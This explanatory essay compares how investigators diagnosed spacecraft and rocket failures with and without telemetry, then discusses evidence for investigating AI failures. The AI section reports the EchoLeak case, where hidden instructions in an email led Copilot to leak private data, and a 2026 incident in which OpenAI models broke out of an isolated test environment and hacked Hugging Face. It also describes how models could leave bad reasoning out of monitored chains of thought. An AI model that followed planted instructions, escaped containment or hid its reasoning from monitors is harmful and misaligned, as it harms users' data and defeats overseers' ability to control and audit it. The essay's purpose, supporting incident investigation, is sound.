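Although it had no flight data, the board found "compelling evidence" for one cause, a flaw in the software that detected touchdown. Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or they might tip the lander over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to shut them down. But when the legs sprang open at about 1,500 metres, the jolt could briefly trigger the sensors.

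JPL's board described how the computer would have handled a false signal:

1. The computer read each sensor 100 times a second, starting before the lander entered the atmosphere.
2. If a sensor signalled touchdown twice in a row, the computer recorded that this leg had landed.
3. The sensor returned to normal after the jolt, but the computer kept the record.
4. At 40 metres, the computer checked for sensors that were stuck on. None was, so they all passed.
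5. The computer acted on the old record and shut down the engines.

The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres a second when the engines stopped, and would have hit the ground at about 22 metres a second (roughly 80 kilometres an hour) instead of the planned 2.4. Engineers working on the next lander, due to fly in 2001, corrected the fault with one line of code that reset the record.

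A false signal mattered only if it lasted long enough. The readings were 10 milliseconds apart, so a signal shorter than that could never register twice, while one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. In between:

chance of registering twice = (duration in milliseconds − 10) ÷ 10

Engineers opened the 2001 lander's legs twice in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The false signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in one test and 16, 12 and 25 in the other. Each test produced one signal long enough that it would certainly have stopped the engines. Even three signals of 12, 16 and 12 milliseconds would have had a combined chance of about 74% of stopping them, if the timing on each leg was independent. Harwood (2000) reports in *NASA orders sweeping changes after Mars failures* that Tom Young, who led NASA's independent team, described a slightly larger set of tests, in which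 the sensors tripped four times out of five.

The project had several chances to find the fault before launch. A leg test on 16 June 1997 produced the false signals, but when engineers reviewed the code two weeks later, the sensor specialist wasn't there. In June 1998, technicians opened the legs with the flight software running, but someone had wired the sensors incorrectly because of a mistake in a drawing. They fixed the wiring and checked the sensors by pushing up on the footpads, but never repeated the leg test.

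After NASA lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, more than 50 senior JPL specialists drew up a fault tree for the coming landing. They included a premature touchdown signal, but were satisfied with the software description from Lockheed Martin, the lander's builder. Spaceflight Now reported that engineers could have sent the lander a software correction before it arrived if they had recognised the problem. They found it only later, in a test of the 2001 lander, when an engineer pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised that the engines still shut down.

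The board thought there was "little doubt" about the probable cause, but these tests show only what would have happened if the lander had reached the last part of its descent, and there is no evidence that it did. If the carrier had failed to release the three spacecraft, for example, that single fault would explain why all three went silent. The board considered this unlikely because the release circuits had worked in tests, but couldn't rule it out.

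The flaw came to light in January 2000, within two months of the loss, so the missing telemetry caused little delay in finding it. The lack of data may have had more effect on what NASA did next. The board made 23 recommendations for the 2001 lander, covering its fuel lines, radar, antennas and control system as well as its software. With data from the descent, NASA might have been able to concentrate on fewer of them.

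Missing data can't have been the main reason NASA cancelled the 2001 landing. Investigators knew that Mars Climate Orbiter had failed because Lockheed Martin supplied figures in English units where JPL expected metric ones. Young's team also found that the two missions had inexperienced managers and were underfunded by at least 30%. A complete recording of the descent would not have solved either problem. NASA later finished the 2001 lander and flew it as Phoenix, which transmitted during its descent and landed safely in May 2008.

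### Schiaparelli: a similar mistake, with telemetry

In 2016, the European Space Agency (ESA) lost a Mars lander whose computer also registered a landing while the craft was still in the air. This one, a test vehicle called Schiaparelli, transmitted data throughout its descent on 19 October to the spacecraft that had carried it to Mars. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) gave the cause five weeks later and reported that engineers had reproduced the failure in computer simulations.

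Schiaparelli's parachute opened normally at an altitude of 12 kilometres, but the lander then rotated faster than engineers had expected. Its motion sensor reached the top of its range and stayed there for about a second. The software treated the maximum reading as the true rate of rotation, and therefore badly misjudged which way the lander was pointing. West East Space, which reproduces the inquiry's timeline, gives the error as about 165 degrees, meaning the computer calculated that the lander was almost upside down.

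The radar was working properly, but it measured distance along its own line of sight, and the computer had to convert this into height:

height = measured distance × cos(angle from the vertical)

The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a measured distance of 4 kilometres would become a height of minus 3.9 kilometres. The software had no check for impossible heights. It released the parachute, fired the braking thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, and switched on the equipment meant for use on the ground. Schiaparelli was still 3.7 kilometres up, and it hit the surface at about 540 kilometres an hour.

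The inquiry also found an organisational fault behind the error. Engineers had believed the motion sensor would stay at its limit for only 15 milliseconds, because nobody had recorded the true figure when accepting the part from its supplier. If the sensor had recovered that quickly, the same false rotation would have added only about 2.5 degrees.

Schiaparelli's investigators reached a probable cause only slightly faster than Mars Polar Lander's. Telemetry helped them more by showing which parts had worked. The heat shield had protected the lander and the radar had given good readings, so ESA had no reason to redesign either. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* called the live data crucial to the analysis. Jan Wörner, ESA's head at the time, said that if the sensor had stayed within its range and the lander had touched down safely, engineers would probably have missed other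 weaknesses in the design.

Although ESA diagnosed the Schiaparelli crash quickly, its next Mars lander, a rover, had still not launched ten years later. ESA postponed the rover's planned 2020 launch, partly because parachutes tore in tests, and then ended its partnership with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

### Beagle 2: eleven years without a location

Before Schiaparelli, ESA had tried once to put a lander on Mars. In December 2003, its Mars Express spacecraft released Beagle 2, a small British lander that could not transmit during its descent. Beagle 2 was due to land on Christmas Day, but controllers never received a signal from it.

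The mission team concluded in *Internal Beagle 2 Failure Investigation* (2004) that it could not identify an exact cause, but that Beagle 2 had probably failed during the risky period that began when it entered the atmosphere. The team's long list of possible causes included unusual atmospheric conditions, a broken heat shield, electronics damaged by shocks, a damaged antenna, and folded parts that failed to open, according to Times Higher Education's *Report examines possible reasons for Beagle 2 disappearance*.

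According to Times Higher Education's *Lessons learnt from Beagle 2 and plans to implement recommendations* (2004), a separate inquiry for ESA and the British government found a few credible causes but couldn't confidently identify a single technical failure either. Its 19 recommendations included better knowledge of airbags and parachutes, and measures to stop the discarded heat shield and covers from hitting the lander. It also asked that future landers transmit at least minimal telemetry during entry and descent, as Schiaparelli later did.

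In January 2015, scientists announced that they had found Beagle 2 in photographs taken from orbit. It was on the surface of Mars, near the middle of its planned landing area. ESA's *Beagle 2 lander found on Mars* reported that the lander appeared to have opened only one to three of its four solar panels. *Identification of the Beagle 2 lander on Mars* (Bridges, Clemmet and colleagues, 2017) concluded that entry, parachute and landing had worked as planned, and that perhaps only the final opening of the panels had failed. With a panel still closed, the lander could not communicate.

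So the team's best guess in 2004 was probably wrong about when the failure happened, although a hard landing may have damaged the panels. The team had listed failure to unfold as a possibility from the start, but had no evidence to favor it over the others. Telemetry from the descent would have narrowed the possibilities by showing that Beagle 2 had reached the ground. It probably would not have shown why a panel stuck, because that happened after the landing.

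The missing data probably didn't delay European exploration much. Beagle 2 was a single lander with no immediate successor, and the inquiry put much of the blame on how ESA and Britain had set up the project. They had treated the lander as just another instrument on Mars Express, with a tight budget and a fixed launch date. The full inquiry report, which ESA and Britain at first withheld, concluded that Beagle 2 should never have been approved, according to Times Higher Education's *Beagle 2 mission should never have got off the ground, concludes inquiry* (2005).

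### CONTOUR: an engine burn that nobody watched

Mars landers descend far from Earth and have very little mass to spare for extra equipment, which helps explain why data from their failures is missing. But CONTOUR, a NASA probe meant to visit at least two comets, was still orbiting Earth when it failed. On 15 August 2002, it was due to fire a solid-fuel motor, built into the body of the spacecraft, to leave Earth orbit. According to NASA, the motor fired over the Indian Ocean while the probe was out of radio contact, and controllers never heard from it again. Telescopes later found several objects near its expected path, so it had evidently broken up.

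The investigators thought the motor's exhaust had probably heated the CONTOUR spacecraft until its structure failed. NASA's *CONTOUR mishap board completes investigation* (2003) also lists three other possible causes: motor failure, a collision with debris or a meteoroid, and a spin out of control. The board could not rule these out because it had no telemetry, no observations of the burn and no wreckage.

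The fix depends on which explanation is right. If exhaust overheated the structure, engineers need to move the motor or add insulation, but neither would help if the motor exploded. With a few temperature and motion readings, engineers could probably have distinguished overheating from loss of control. An explosion and a collision would have been harder to tell apart, since both could end the signal without warning.

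NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2003) records that the CONTOUR mission could have had telemetry or visual coverage of the burn. NASA never built a replacement, so nobody can measure how much the uncertainty would have delayed a second attempt.

### Watching V-2s fall

The V-2, the German missile of the Second World War, shows what engineers can do when a failure recurs across flights and their instruments provide little information. From November 1943, the army test-fired V-2s from Blizna in occupied Poland. Many flew normally most of the way, then broke up a few kilometres above the target.

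The engineers' simple telemetry system could transmit only a few quantities, and the missiles broke up far from the launch site. Because the Earth curves, a receiver on the ground loses the signal from a rocket 250 kilometres away when the rocket falls below a height of about 4 or 5 kilometres. The missiles were breaking up close to that height.

So Walter Dornberger, the officer in charge of the programme, and Wernher von Braun, its technical director, went to the target area to watch the V-2s come down. One landed close enough to von Braun to throw him off his feet. Engineers also fired some V-2s almost straight up from the Baltic coast so that they would fall back within view of the instruments there.

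An observer on the ground could see that a missile had broken up, but not whether a tank or the outer skin had failed first, so the engineers had to try one repair after another. They insulated the tanks and later strengthened the front of the body with a metal sleeve. The sleeve made breakups much less common but didn't eliminate them, and Germany began firing V-2s at cities in September 1944 with the problem only partly solved.

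Better data would probably have shortened this work, since each attempted repair needed new flights to test it. But the breakups account for only part of the V-2's delay. Engines also cut out early, some missiles exploded soon after launch, and Allied bombing had disrupted the main research centre at Peenemünde. Concentration camp prisoners built the production missiles under murderous conditions, and many missiles had manufacturing faults.

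### Discoverer: flying instruments instead of a camera

American engineers faced another run of failures with Corona, the first US photographic spy satellites. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Air Force launched them under the cover of a scientific programme called Discoverer. Each satellite was supposed to photograph the Soviet Union and drop its film to Earth in a capsule, which an aircraft would catch by its parachute.

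Between February 1959 and June 1960, the United States launched 12 Discoverer satellites and recovered nothing. At least five never reached orbit. On others, the camera stopped working, the satellite failed to hold steady, or the capsule came down in the wrong place. Discoverer 11, in April 1960, was the first whose camera worked throughout, but its capsule disappeared after leaving the satellite. Engineers blamed the small rockets meant to steady the capsule by spinning it. Rockets of this kind had also exploded in ground tests.

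The programme then flew Discoverers 12 and 13 with diagnostic instruments in place of a camera, so that engineers could follow what happened to the capsule. Discoverer 12 was no help, because its upper stage failed and it never reached orbit. On 11 August 1960 the Navy recovered Discoverer 13's capsule from the Pacific, the first object anyone had brought back from orbit. Discoverer 14 carried a camera, and an aircraft caught its film eight days later.

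Replacing the spin rockets with jets of cold gas probably contributed more to the recovery than the instruments did, because engineers had identified the rockets as a likely cause before either diagnostic flight. The instruments let the engineers check that the whole sequence had worked before they risked another camera.

Missing data were also not the main reason Corona took so long. More measurements of the capsule could not have saved satellites that never reached orbit. Failures also continued after the programme's first success. In September 1960, Discoverer 15's capsule landed off target and sank before anyone could retrieve it. Still, the decision to fly without a camera was the opposite of the one made on Mars Polar Lander. Corona's managers could give up a flight's photographs because they knew more satellites would follow within weeks.

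### When ground tests can take the place of flight data

Mars Polar Lander is good evidence that engineers can sometimes find a serious fault without any data from the flight. The software flaw existed before launch and would have been just as easy to correct then. Technicians might well have found it if they had repeated one leg test in 1998 with the wiring fixed.

But conditions were unusually favourable. Lockheed Martin had a nearly identical lander on the ground with the same design flaw. Engineers could also reproduce the trigger, a leg springing open in the cold, in a test chamber. They would have been far less likely to find a fault unique to the lost spacecraft, such as a cracked pipe or a micrometeoroid hole.

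The Deep Space 2 probes were on the same flight and left just as little data, but the investigation into their loss was much less successful. The probes had to survive hitting Mars at about 200 metres a second. According to JPL, engineers had carried out more than 50 impact tests on parts and partial assemblies, but never on a complete, powered probe. They had planned such a test but dropped it to save time. The batteries that flew had arrived too late for impact testing, and nobody had tested the antenna in air as thin as Mars's, where its sharp tips might have caused an electrical discharge.

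The board found four plausible causes and had no reason to prefer any of them. The probes might have bounced, their electronics or batteries might have failed on impact, their antennas might have discharged, or a probe might have come to rest on its side. The board recommended building at least one more probe and testing it fully assembled and powered on, which might show that a particular part was too weak. But with several untested parts, engineers could easily find more than one weakness, and without flight data they would not know which had ended the mission.

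## Well-instrumented rockets that failed again

Engineers with plenty of flight data can still lose the next vehicle. SpaceX lost three Starship upper stages in a row in the first five months of 2025, each while it was sending telemetry. United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, had two similar booster failures on its Vulcan rocket 16 months apart, then lost a Vulcan to what appears to be a different fault. NASA had inspected damaged booster seals for years before the Challenger accident.

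A second loss is evidence that engineers failed to learn only if it is related to the first. Suppose a new rocket has five hidden faults, each with a 20% chance of destroying any given flight. Its first flight has about a 33% chance of success. If engineers find and repair one fault after each loss, the chance rises to 41% for the second flight and 51% for the third. They would still lose all three flights about 19% of the time, even if every investigation was correct.

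### Three Starships and three causes

Flight 7 of SpaceX's Starship, in January 2025, was the first with a redesigned upper stage, which has six Raptor engines, three of them built for use in a vacuum. About two minutes into the upper stage's burn, a flash appeared near a vacuum engine in the "attic", a space between the oxygen tank and the rear heat shield. Sensors there then recorded rising pressure, a sign of a leak. According to Wccftech's *SpaceX Spills The Beans On Starship Flight 7's Surprising Mid-Air Explosion*, a second flash followed, five of the six engines shut down in a controlled sequence, and the last telemetry arrived 8 minutes 20 seconds after liftoff.

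SpaceX concluded that the ship had probably vibrated several times more strongly than in ground tests, and that the vibration had made the propulsion system leak. A large difference of this kind can have a small cause. Every pipe has a natural frequency at which it vibrates most easily. If something shakes a lightly damped pipe at a somewhat lower frequency, the motion grows by roughly:

amplification ≈ 1 ÷ (1 − (shaking frequency ÷ natural frequency)²)

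A vibration at 80% of the pipe's natural frequency moves the pipe about 2.8 times as far as a slow push of the same strength, and one at 95% moves it about 10 times as far. The frequencies can easily shift by that much between a test stand and flight, because the stand changes how the ship is held.

To recreate the vibration, engineers fired the next ship's engines on the ground for 60 seconds, at several thrust levels and with three arrangements of the pipes that feed the vacuum engines. SatNews (2025) reports that SpaceX then changed the pipes, the propellant temperatures and the thrust. SpaceX also added vents and a nitrogen purge to the attic to make leaking propellant less likely to catch fire.

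That ship flew on 6 March as Flight 8, and SpaceX lost it at almost the same point in the ascent. *SpaceX reveals why its Starship Flight 8 Ship exploded* (Dinner, 2025) describes a flash near one of the centre engines, after which that engine and three others stopped. The ship tumbled, and SpaceX lost contact about two minutes after the flash. SpaceX identified the most probable cause as a hardware failure in the centre engine that let propellants mix and ignite.

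SpaceX said the two ships had failed for different reasons, but The Space Review's *Starship setbacks and strategies* (2025) notes that the company did not disclose details of the hardware failure. Outsiders therefore can't check whether vibration contributed again. SpaceX's fixes after both losses included adding a nitrogen purge. The fault that started the Flight 8 accident was probably new, but both ships were vulnerable to escaped propellant near their engines.

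The ground test before Flight 8 lasted a minute, but the first flash on Flight 7 came two minutes into the burn, so the test could not have settled much about a whole ascent. SpaceX ran more than 100 long-duration engine firings for the Flight 8 investigation. It also tightened important joints and improved the system that drains propellant.

On Flight 9, on 27 May, the ship completed its ascent burn, but a new fault began about halfway through. Pressure fell in the main methane tank and rose in the nose cone just above it. Either reading alone could have several explanations, but together they pointed to gas leaking from the tank into the nose cone. The leak eventually left the ship unable to control its orientation. The ship vented its remaining propellant and fell back into the atmosphere, and SpaceX lost contact about 46 minutes after liftoff.

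*SpaceX completes investigation into recent Starship failures* (Dinner, 2025) reports that SpaceX traced the leak to a diffuser, which spreads gas into the fuel tank to keep it under pressure. Engineers reproduced the failure on the ground, redesigned the diffuser and ran the new version for ten times its expected life. This is the clearest diagnosis of the three, because the flight readings showed where the gas went and the ground test showed how the part broke.

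Flight 9's booster also exploded, during its landing burn. SpaceX had deliberately brought it down at a steeper angle to the airflow than before, and Astronomy's *SpaceX dissects Starship issues ahead of Flight 10* reports that the loads exceeded what a fuel transfer tube could withstand. Because engineers were trying to find a limit, this loss is little evidence of whether they had learned from earlier flights.

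Flights 10 and 11 reached their planned splashdowns later in 2025. Overall, the record suggests that SpaceX learned from its data, but one fault at a time.

SpaceX launched both Flight 8 and Flight 9 before the FAA had closed the investigation into the previous loss. According to the fan-written Starship SpaceX Wiki, the FAA closed the Flight 7 case on 28 March, three weeks after Flight 8, with 11 corrective actions. SpaceX might have learned more between flights if it had waited longer. But if it is right about the causes, completing the investigation into Flight 7's vibrating pipe would not have exposed the faulty engine on Flight 8. Scientific American's *SpaceX's Ninth Starship Test Flight Delivers Mixed Results* describes the company's approach as "test to failure". Flying early produces readings that no test stand can, but other people bear some of the risk. The FAA confirmed that debris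 from Flight 7 had slightly damaged a car in Turks and Caicos.

### A damaged bottle with normal readings

Another SpaceX ship exploded on a test stand on 18 June 2025 while crews were loading propellant. The company blamed "undetectable or under-screened damage" to a composite-wrapped nitrogen pressure vessel in the payload bay.

An ordinary pressure sensor is little help with this kind of fault, because a damaged bottle holds the same pressure as a sound one until it bursts. Engineers needed better inspection before the test more than they needed extra sensor channels during it. SpaceX lowered the bottles' operating pressure, fitted protective covers during assembly and introduced a way to look for internal damage without cutting a bottle open.

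### Version 3 in 2026

Starship's next version, with a new model of the Raptor engine, first flew on 22 May 2026 as Flight 12. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) reports that one of the booster's 33 engines stopped 1 minute 42 seconds after liftoff. After separation, the booster could not light all the engines it needed to fly back toward the launch site, and it hit the water hard. The ship also lost a vacuum engine but reached its planned splashdown site. The FAA required an investigation because of the booster's failure.

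On Flight 13, in July, the ship released its satellites and splashed down as planned, and Scientific American judged the test mostly successful. On Flight 15, on 13 November, the booster lit 32 of its 33 engines for the return burn, according to Malik (2026), in *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' landing catch after launch*. But it detected a guidance problem, diverted from the launch tower meant to catch it, and exploded just above the sea. The next day SpaceX caught a returning ship for the first time.

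The engine-restart problem did not recur on Flight 15, and the booster flew far enough for a different problem to appear. The losses of 2025 had also begun with the first flight of a new version. When engineers redesign a rocket, some of what they learned about the old one no longer applies, so a company that redesigns often will keep finding new faults even if it fixes each one properly.

### A nozzle that failed twice

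Vulcan's failures are more troubling in this respect, because the same part failed twice. The rocket uses solid-fuel boosters made by Northrop Grumman. On its second flight, in October 2024, the nozzle on one of its two boosters disintegrated. The main engines compensated, and the rocket reached its intended orbit.

Investigators had unusually good evidence. Besides the flight data, they had pieces of the nozzle that had landed near the launch pad, the boosters ULA had recovered from the ocean, and trimmings left over from manufacture. In March 2025, Tory Bruno, then ULA's chief executive, announced that they had found the root cause, a manufacturing defect in an insulator inside the nozzle. Northrop Grumman had test-fired a motor to confirm the repair and was screening new parts for the defect. Bruno said the details were proprietary.

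All four boosters worked on Vulcan's third flight. Aerospace News reports that before the fourth, ULA's interim chief executive, John Elbon, said of the rocket's anomalies, "Those are behind us now." On 12 February 2026, less than 30 seconds into the fourth flight, a nozzle failed on one of the four boosters. The rocket again delivered its payload.

The repeat failure has at least three possible explanations. The first investigation may have found a real defect that was not the main cause. It may have been right about the cause, but the screening missed another bad part. Or the second nozzle may have failed in a new way that looked similar from outside. As with SpaceX's broken strut, whether screening is enough depends on which explanation is correct.

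Investigators had poorer evidence the second time. Spaceflight Now's *ULA confirms successful solid rocket booster test as Vulcan anomaly investigation continues* reports that Gary Wentz, a ULA vice president, said the nozzle pieces had fallen in water probably too deep for recovery. But investigators had some debris to examine by August, when a spokesperson said ULA would not fly until it had identified the root cause, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion*.

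By late October, ULA had changed its wording, saying that investigators had identified "several potential contributors" and mitigated them by improving the nozzle's design and manufacture. It planned to fly while testing continued, according to Spaceflight Now's *United Launch Alliance announces mid-November return to flight for Vulcan rocket* (2026). ULA did not publicly name a single root cause. The redesign may suggest that engineers no longer thought screening was enough, although work on a better nozzle had begun by April, when Northrop Grumman tested one.

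Vulcan flew again on 15 November with six of the improved boosters, and all six appeared to work normally. That is only weak evidence for the repair. Two of the 12 boosters on earlier flights had lost their nozzles. If each of the old boosters had a one-in-six chance of failing, the chance that six of them would all work is:

(5/6)⁶ ≈ 33%

Even if ULA had changed nothing, it would therefore have had about a one-in-three chance of the same result. The four good boosters on the third flight had been similarly reassuring.

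### Vulcan's fuel supply

The 15 November flight failed anyway, with 40 satellites for Amazon's internet service on board. Smith (2026), in *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails*, calls it the first total failure since ULA was formed in 2006. The boosters burned and separated as expected, and the launch looked normal at first, but ULA's *Vulcan Leo 1 updates* (2026) reports that the first stage had underperformed from just after liftoff. When that stage separated, the rocket was too low and too slow. The second stage worked well but could not make up the difference, and ULA lost telemetry about 10 minutes into the flight.

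On 18 November, three days after the Vulcan failure, ULA said that its preliminary review of the flight data pointed to an inadequate supply of fuel to the first stage's two BE-4 engines, rather than to the engines themselves (Xinhua's *Preliminary review points to inadequate fuel supply in Vulcan rocket launch anomaly* (2026)). The engines had been an obvious possible cause because their manufacturer, Blue Origin, had identified a BE-4 fault as the cause of the explosion that destroyed its New Glenn rocket on the launch pad in May.

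ULA did not publish the readings, but engineers can often tell these explanations apart with a few telemetry channels. If a pump inside the engine fails, fuel should still reach the engine's inlet at normal pressure, whereas an inadequate fuel supply should make the inlet pressure fall before the thrust does.

This quick result from telemetry may have saved engineers months of work on the wrong part, but it did not explain why the engine lacked fuel. A blocked pipe, a partly closed valve or low pressure in the fuel tank could each starve an engine, and *ULA traces Vulcan Centaur rocket failure to 'inadequate fuel supply'* (Wall, 2026) reported that the root cause was still under investigation. The flight was also the first by a Vulcan with six boosters, so its fuel system may have met conditions that earlier flights had not tested.

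Each wrong or incomplete diagnosis delays customers' missions. The US Space Force had already stopped using Vulcan for national security missions after the February nozzle failure. Todd Harrison, a space analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, asked how long it would take ULA to regain certification for those missions even after Vulcan flies again (Novelly, 2026, *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"*).

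### Damage that NASA came to expect

NASA's engineers had years of warning about the booster joint that leaked on Challenger. Technicians took the recovered boosters apart after each launch. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, they found that hot gas had eroded a rubber O-ring in one joint by 0.053 inches (1.3 millimetres). They later found damage in the same type of joint on six more flights. In January 1985, after the coldest launch until then, they found blackened grease between the two O-rings of a joint, which meant gas had got past the first ring.

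The joint was not supposed to let gas reach the rings at all. But each damaged ring had held long enough, and managers began to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In a test, a ring failed only when engineers cut it about three times as deep as the erosion seen in flight, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Presidential Commission, objected that a safety factor applies to a part that is working as designed. Erosion was a sign that the design was not working, and nobody understood it well enough to know that it would not go deeper. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the gradual acceptance of such damage "the normalization of deviance".

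The evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol recommended waiting for warmer weather. They expected the O-rings to be below freezing, and cold rubber is slower to spring back and close a gap. NASA officials challenged the recommendation, partly because gas had also leaked past a ring on a launch at 75 degrees Fahrenheit (24 degrees Celsius). Morton Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

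Temperature seems to make little difference among the seven flights with damaged joints, whose temperatures ranged from 53 to 75 degrees. A link between temperature and damage appears when the undamaged flights are included. The table covers the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA recovered.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with O-ring damage in these joints | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
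| 53 to 63°F (12 to 17°C) | 4 | 0 |
| 66 to 81°F (19 to 27°C) | 3 | 16 |

If temperature had no effect, there would be about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because the temperature cutoff was chosen after looking at the results. NASA and Morton Thiokol had all these numbers before the launch but did not put them together this way.

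NASA could have seen from its existing data that cold launches were riskier. In July 1985 it imposed a formal launch constraint because of O-ring damage, then waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's. ULA responded differently after Vulcan rockets twice lost a nozzle but still delivered their payloads to orbit. The Space Review reports that ULA first described each event as an "observation", but the company then stopped flying Vulcan for months to investigate.

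### Findings that stayed private

India's Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle (PSLV) had one of the world's better launch records until 2025. On 18 May that year, it failed to put a radar satellite, EOS-09, into orbit. Later that day, V. Narayanan, head of the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), said that pressure had fallen inside the casing of the solid-fuel third stage. ISRO set up a committee to find the cause, but did not publish the committee's report before launching the next PSLV.

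That rocket took off on 12 January 2026 and also failed in its third stage. Narayanan said that near the end of the stage's burn, the rocket's roll rate was disturbed and it left its planned path. It was carrying 16 satellites, including several for foreign customers.

A leak of hot gas through the side of a solid-fuel motor could explain both sets of readings, because it lowers the pressure inside and the escaping jet can twist the rocket. But a fault in the roll-control system could explain the second loss without any leak. Nobody outside the investigations could tell from two short public statements whether ISRO had repaired the wrong thing, repaired the right thing badly, or met a new problem.

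It is harder to show that secrecy contributed to the second loss. The ISRO engineers who had to make the repair had the flight data and the committee's findings. Publishing the report would mainly have helped outsiders, such as customers deciding whether to risk a satellite, or specialists who might have spotted a gap in the reasoning.

Independent reviewers sometimes see reports that are kept from the public. The Space Force took part in the investigation of Vulcan's second nozzle failure, and the FAA reviewed SpaceX's findings on Starship, although the FAA released the company's report on the Flight 7 debris only in heavily redacted form. Vulcan's first nozzle repair is still a warning, because ULA told the public the cause and reported a successful test but withheld the details other engineers would have needed to judge whether the explanation was complete.

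## What can be recorded when an AI model fails

After an AI failure, as after a rocket failure, the company that built the system has most of the evidence. A user who gets a dangerous answer has a copy of the conversation, but usually not the developer's hidden instructions or the model's weights. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, roughly in the order an investigator would examine them.

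| Evidence | What it can show | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and tool logs | What the model received, what it wrote and which actions it took | The developer and the business that deployed the model; users have part of it |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning the model wrote before answering or acting | The developer; users often see only a summary |
| Activations | What the model computed on the way to each word | Anyone with the weights and the exact text can compute them |
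| Saved weights from stages of training | When in training a behaviour appeared | The developer |
| Training data and reward records | Which examples the model learned from, and which answers earned high scores | The developer, and sometimes its data suppliers |

Some developers publish their models' weights, so outsiders can compute those models' activations. Few also publish the training data or the weights from earlier in training.

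### Conversation and tool logs

Logs matter most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers store all of the model's inputs and outputs, including the web pages it reads, along with timestamps and the exact model version. It also recommends keeping logs from the scaffolding, the ordinary software that passes text between a model and its tools. For example, a coding agent might fail to fix a bug only because the scaffolding never passed on the full error message.

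EchoLeak was a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot. An attacker could send someone an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would follow them and reveal private data. Public notices explained this, but to find out why Copilot followed the instructions, investigators would need the email as the model received it, the model's written reasoning and a history of changes to the defences against such attacks.

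Developers may delete a log before anyone discovers the failure it records. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing.

Logs can contain medical questions, passwords and business secrets, so there are good reasons to delete them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even after a company has replaced names with codes. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an incident would be more serious, for example when an agent can make purchases from a user's account.

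### Chain of thought

Logs show what an agent did, and its chain of thought may show why. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons to expect useful evidence in the chain of thought. The first is based on the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, which processes each token (a word or part of a word) through a fixed series of layers. Later tokens can use results from earlier ones, but a result from a high layer can return to a low layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back. A model with 80 layers can therefore do only 80 layers of sequential work before it has to write something down. On a task that needs a longer chain of steps, it has to use its own text as working memory.

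The second reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This tendency is useful but less dependable, because a model could lose it without losing any ability. Even on hard tasks, the text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. Some failures also require very little reasoning; for example, a chatbot can get a drug dose wrong in a single step.

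Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also warn that developers could lose this evidence through their own choices. Large-scale training that rewards only correct final answers may cause the reasoning to drift away from readable English. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to leave out whatever looks bad. Some newer designs do more of their reasoning in activations, where there is no text to read.

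They recommend that developers measure how readable and informative the reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. A developer might go back to an earlier version if the reasoning became harder to monitor during training. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using another language model to score legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer). High scores on both would not prove that the model used the steps it wrote.

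Investigators also need access to the text. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, separately examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that METR quoted the models' reasoning, while OpenAI's report included almost none of it. Readers can check an interpretation of a model's reasoning much more easily when the reasoning is quoted.

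### Three ways to read activations

At each layer, a model represents each token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The simplest way to look for a particular concept in that list is a linear probe. Suppose the developers of the chatbot that recommended ten times the right dose suspect that it went along with a figure the patient had proposed. They could build a probe as follows:

1. Collect 1,000 conversations in which a user proposes a wrong number and 1,000 in which nobody does.
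2. Record the activations from the same layer in each conversation.
3. Have a computer choose a multiplier for each position in the list, so that the weighted sum comes out high for the first group and low for the second.
4. Choose a threshold, and test the probe on conversations that played no part in building it.

The probe then calculates:

score = multiplier₁ × activation₁ + multiplier₂ × activation₂ + …

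If there were only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with multipliers of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, the score would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. With a threshold of 1, the probe would indicate that the user had proposed a wrong number.

A probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. If the conversations with wrong numbers are also longer, the probe may be detecting length. Even if it detects the right concept, that information may not have affected the model's answer. Developers also have to decide which concept to look for, much as rocket engineers have to decide where to put a sensor.

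A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. It is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction:

activation vector ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

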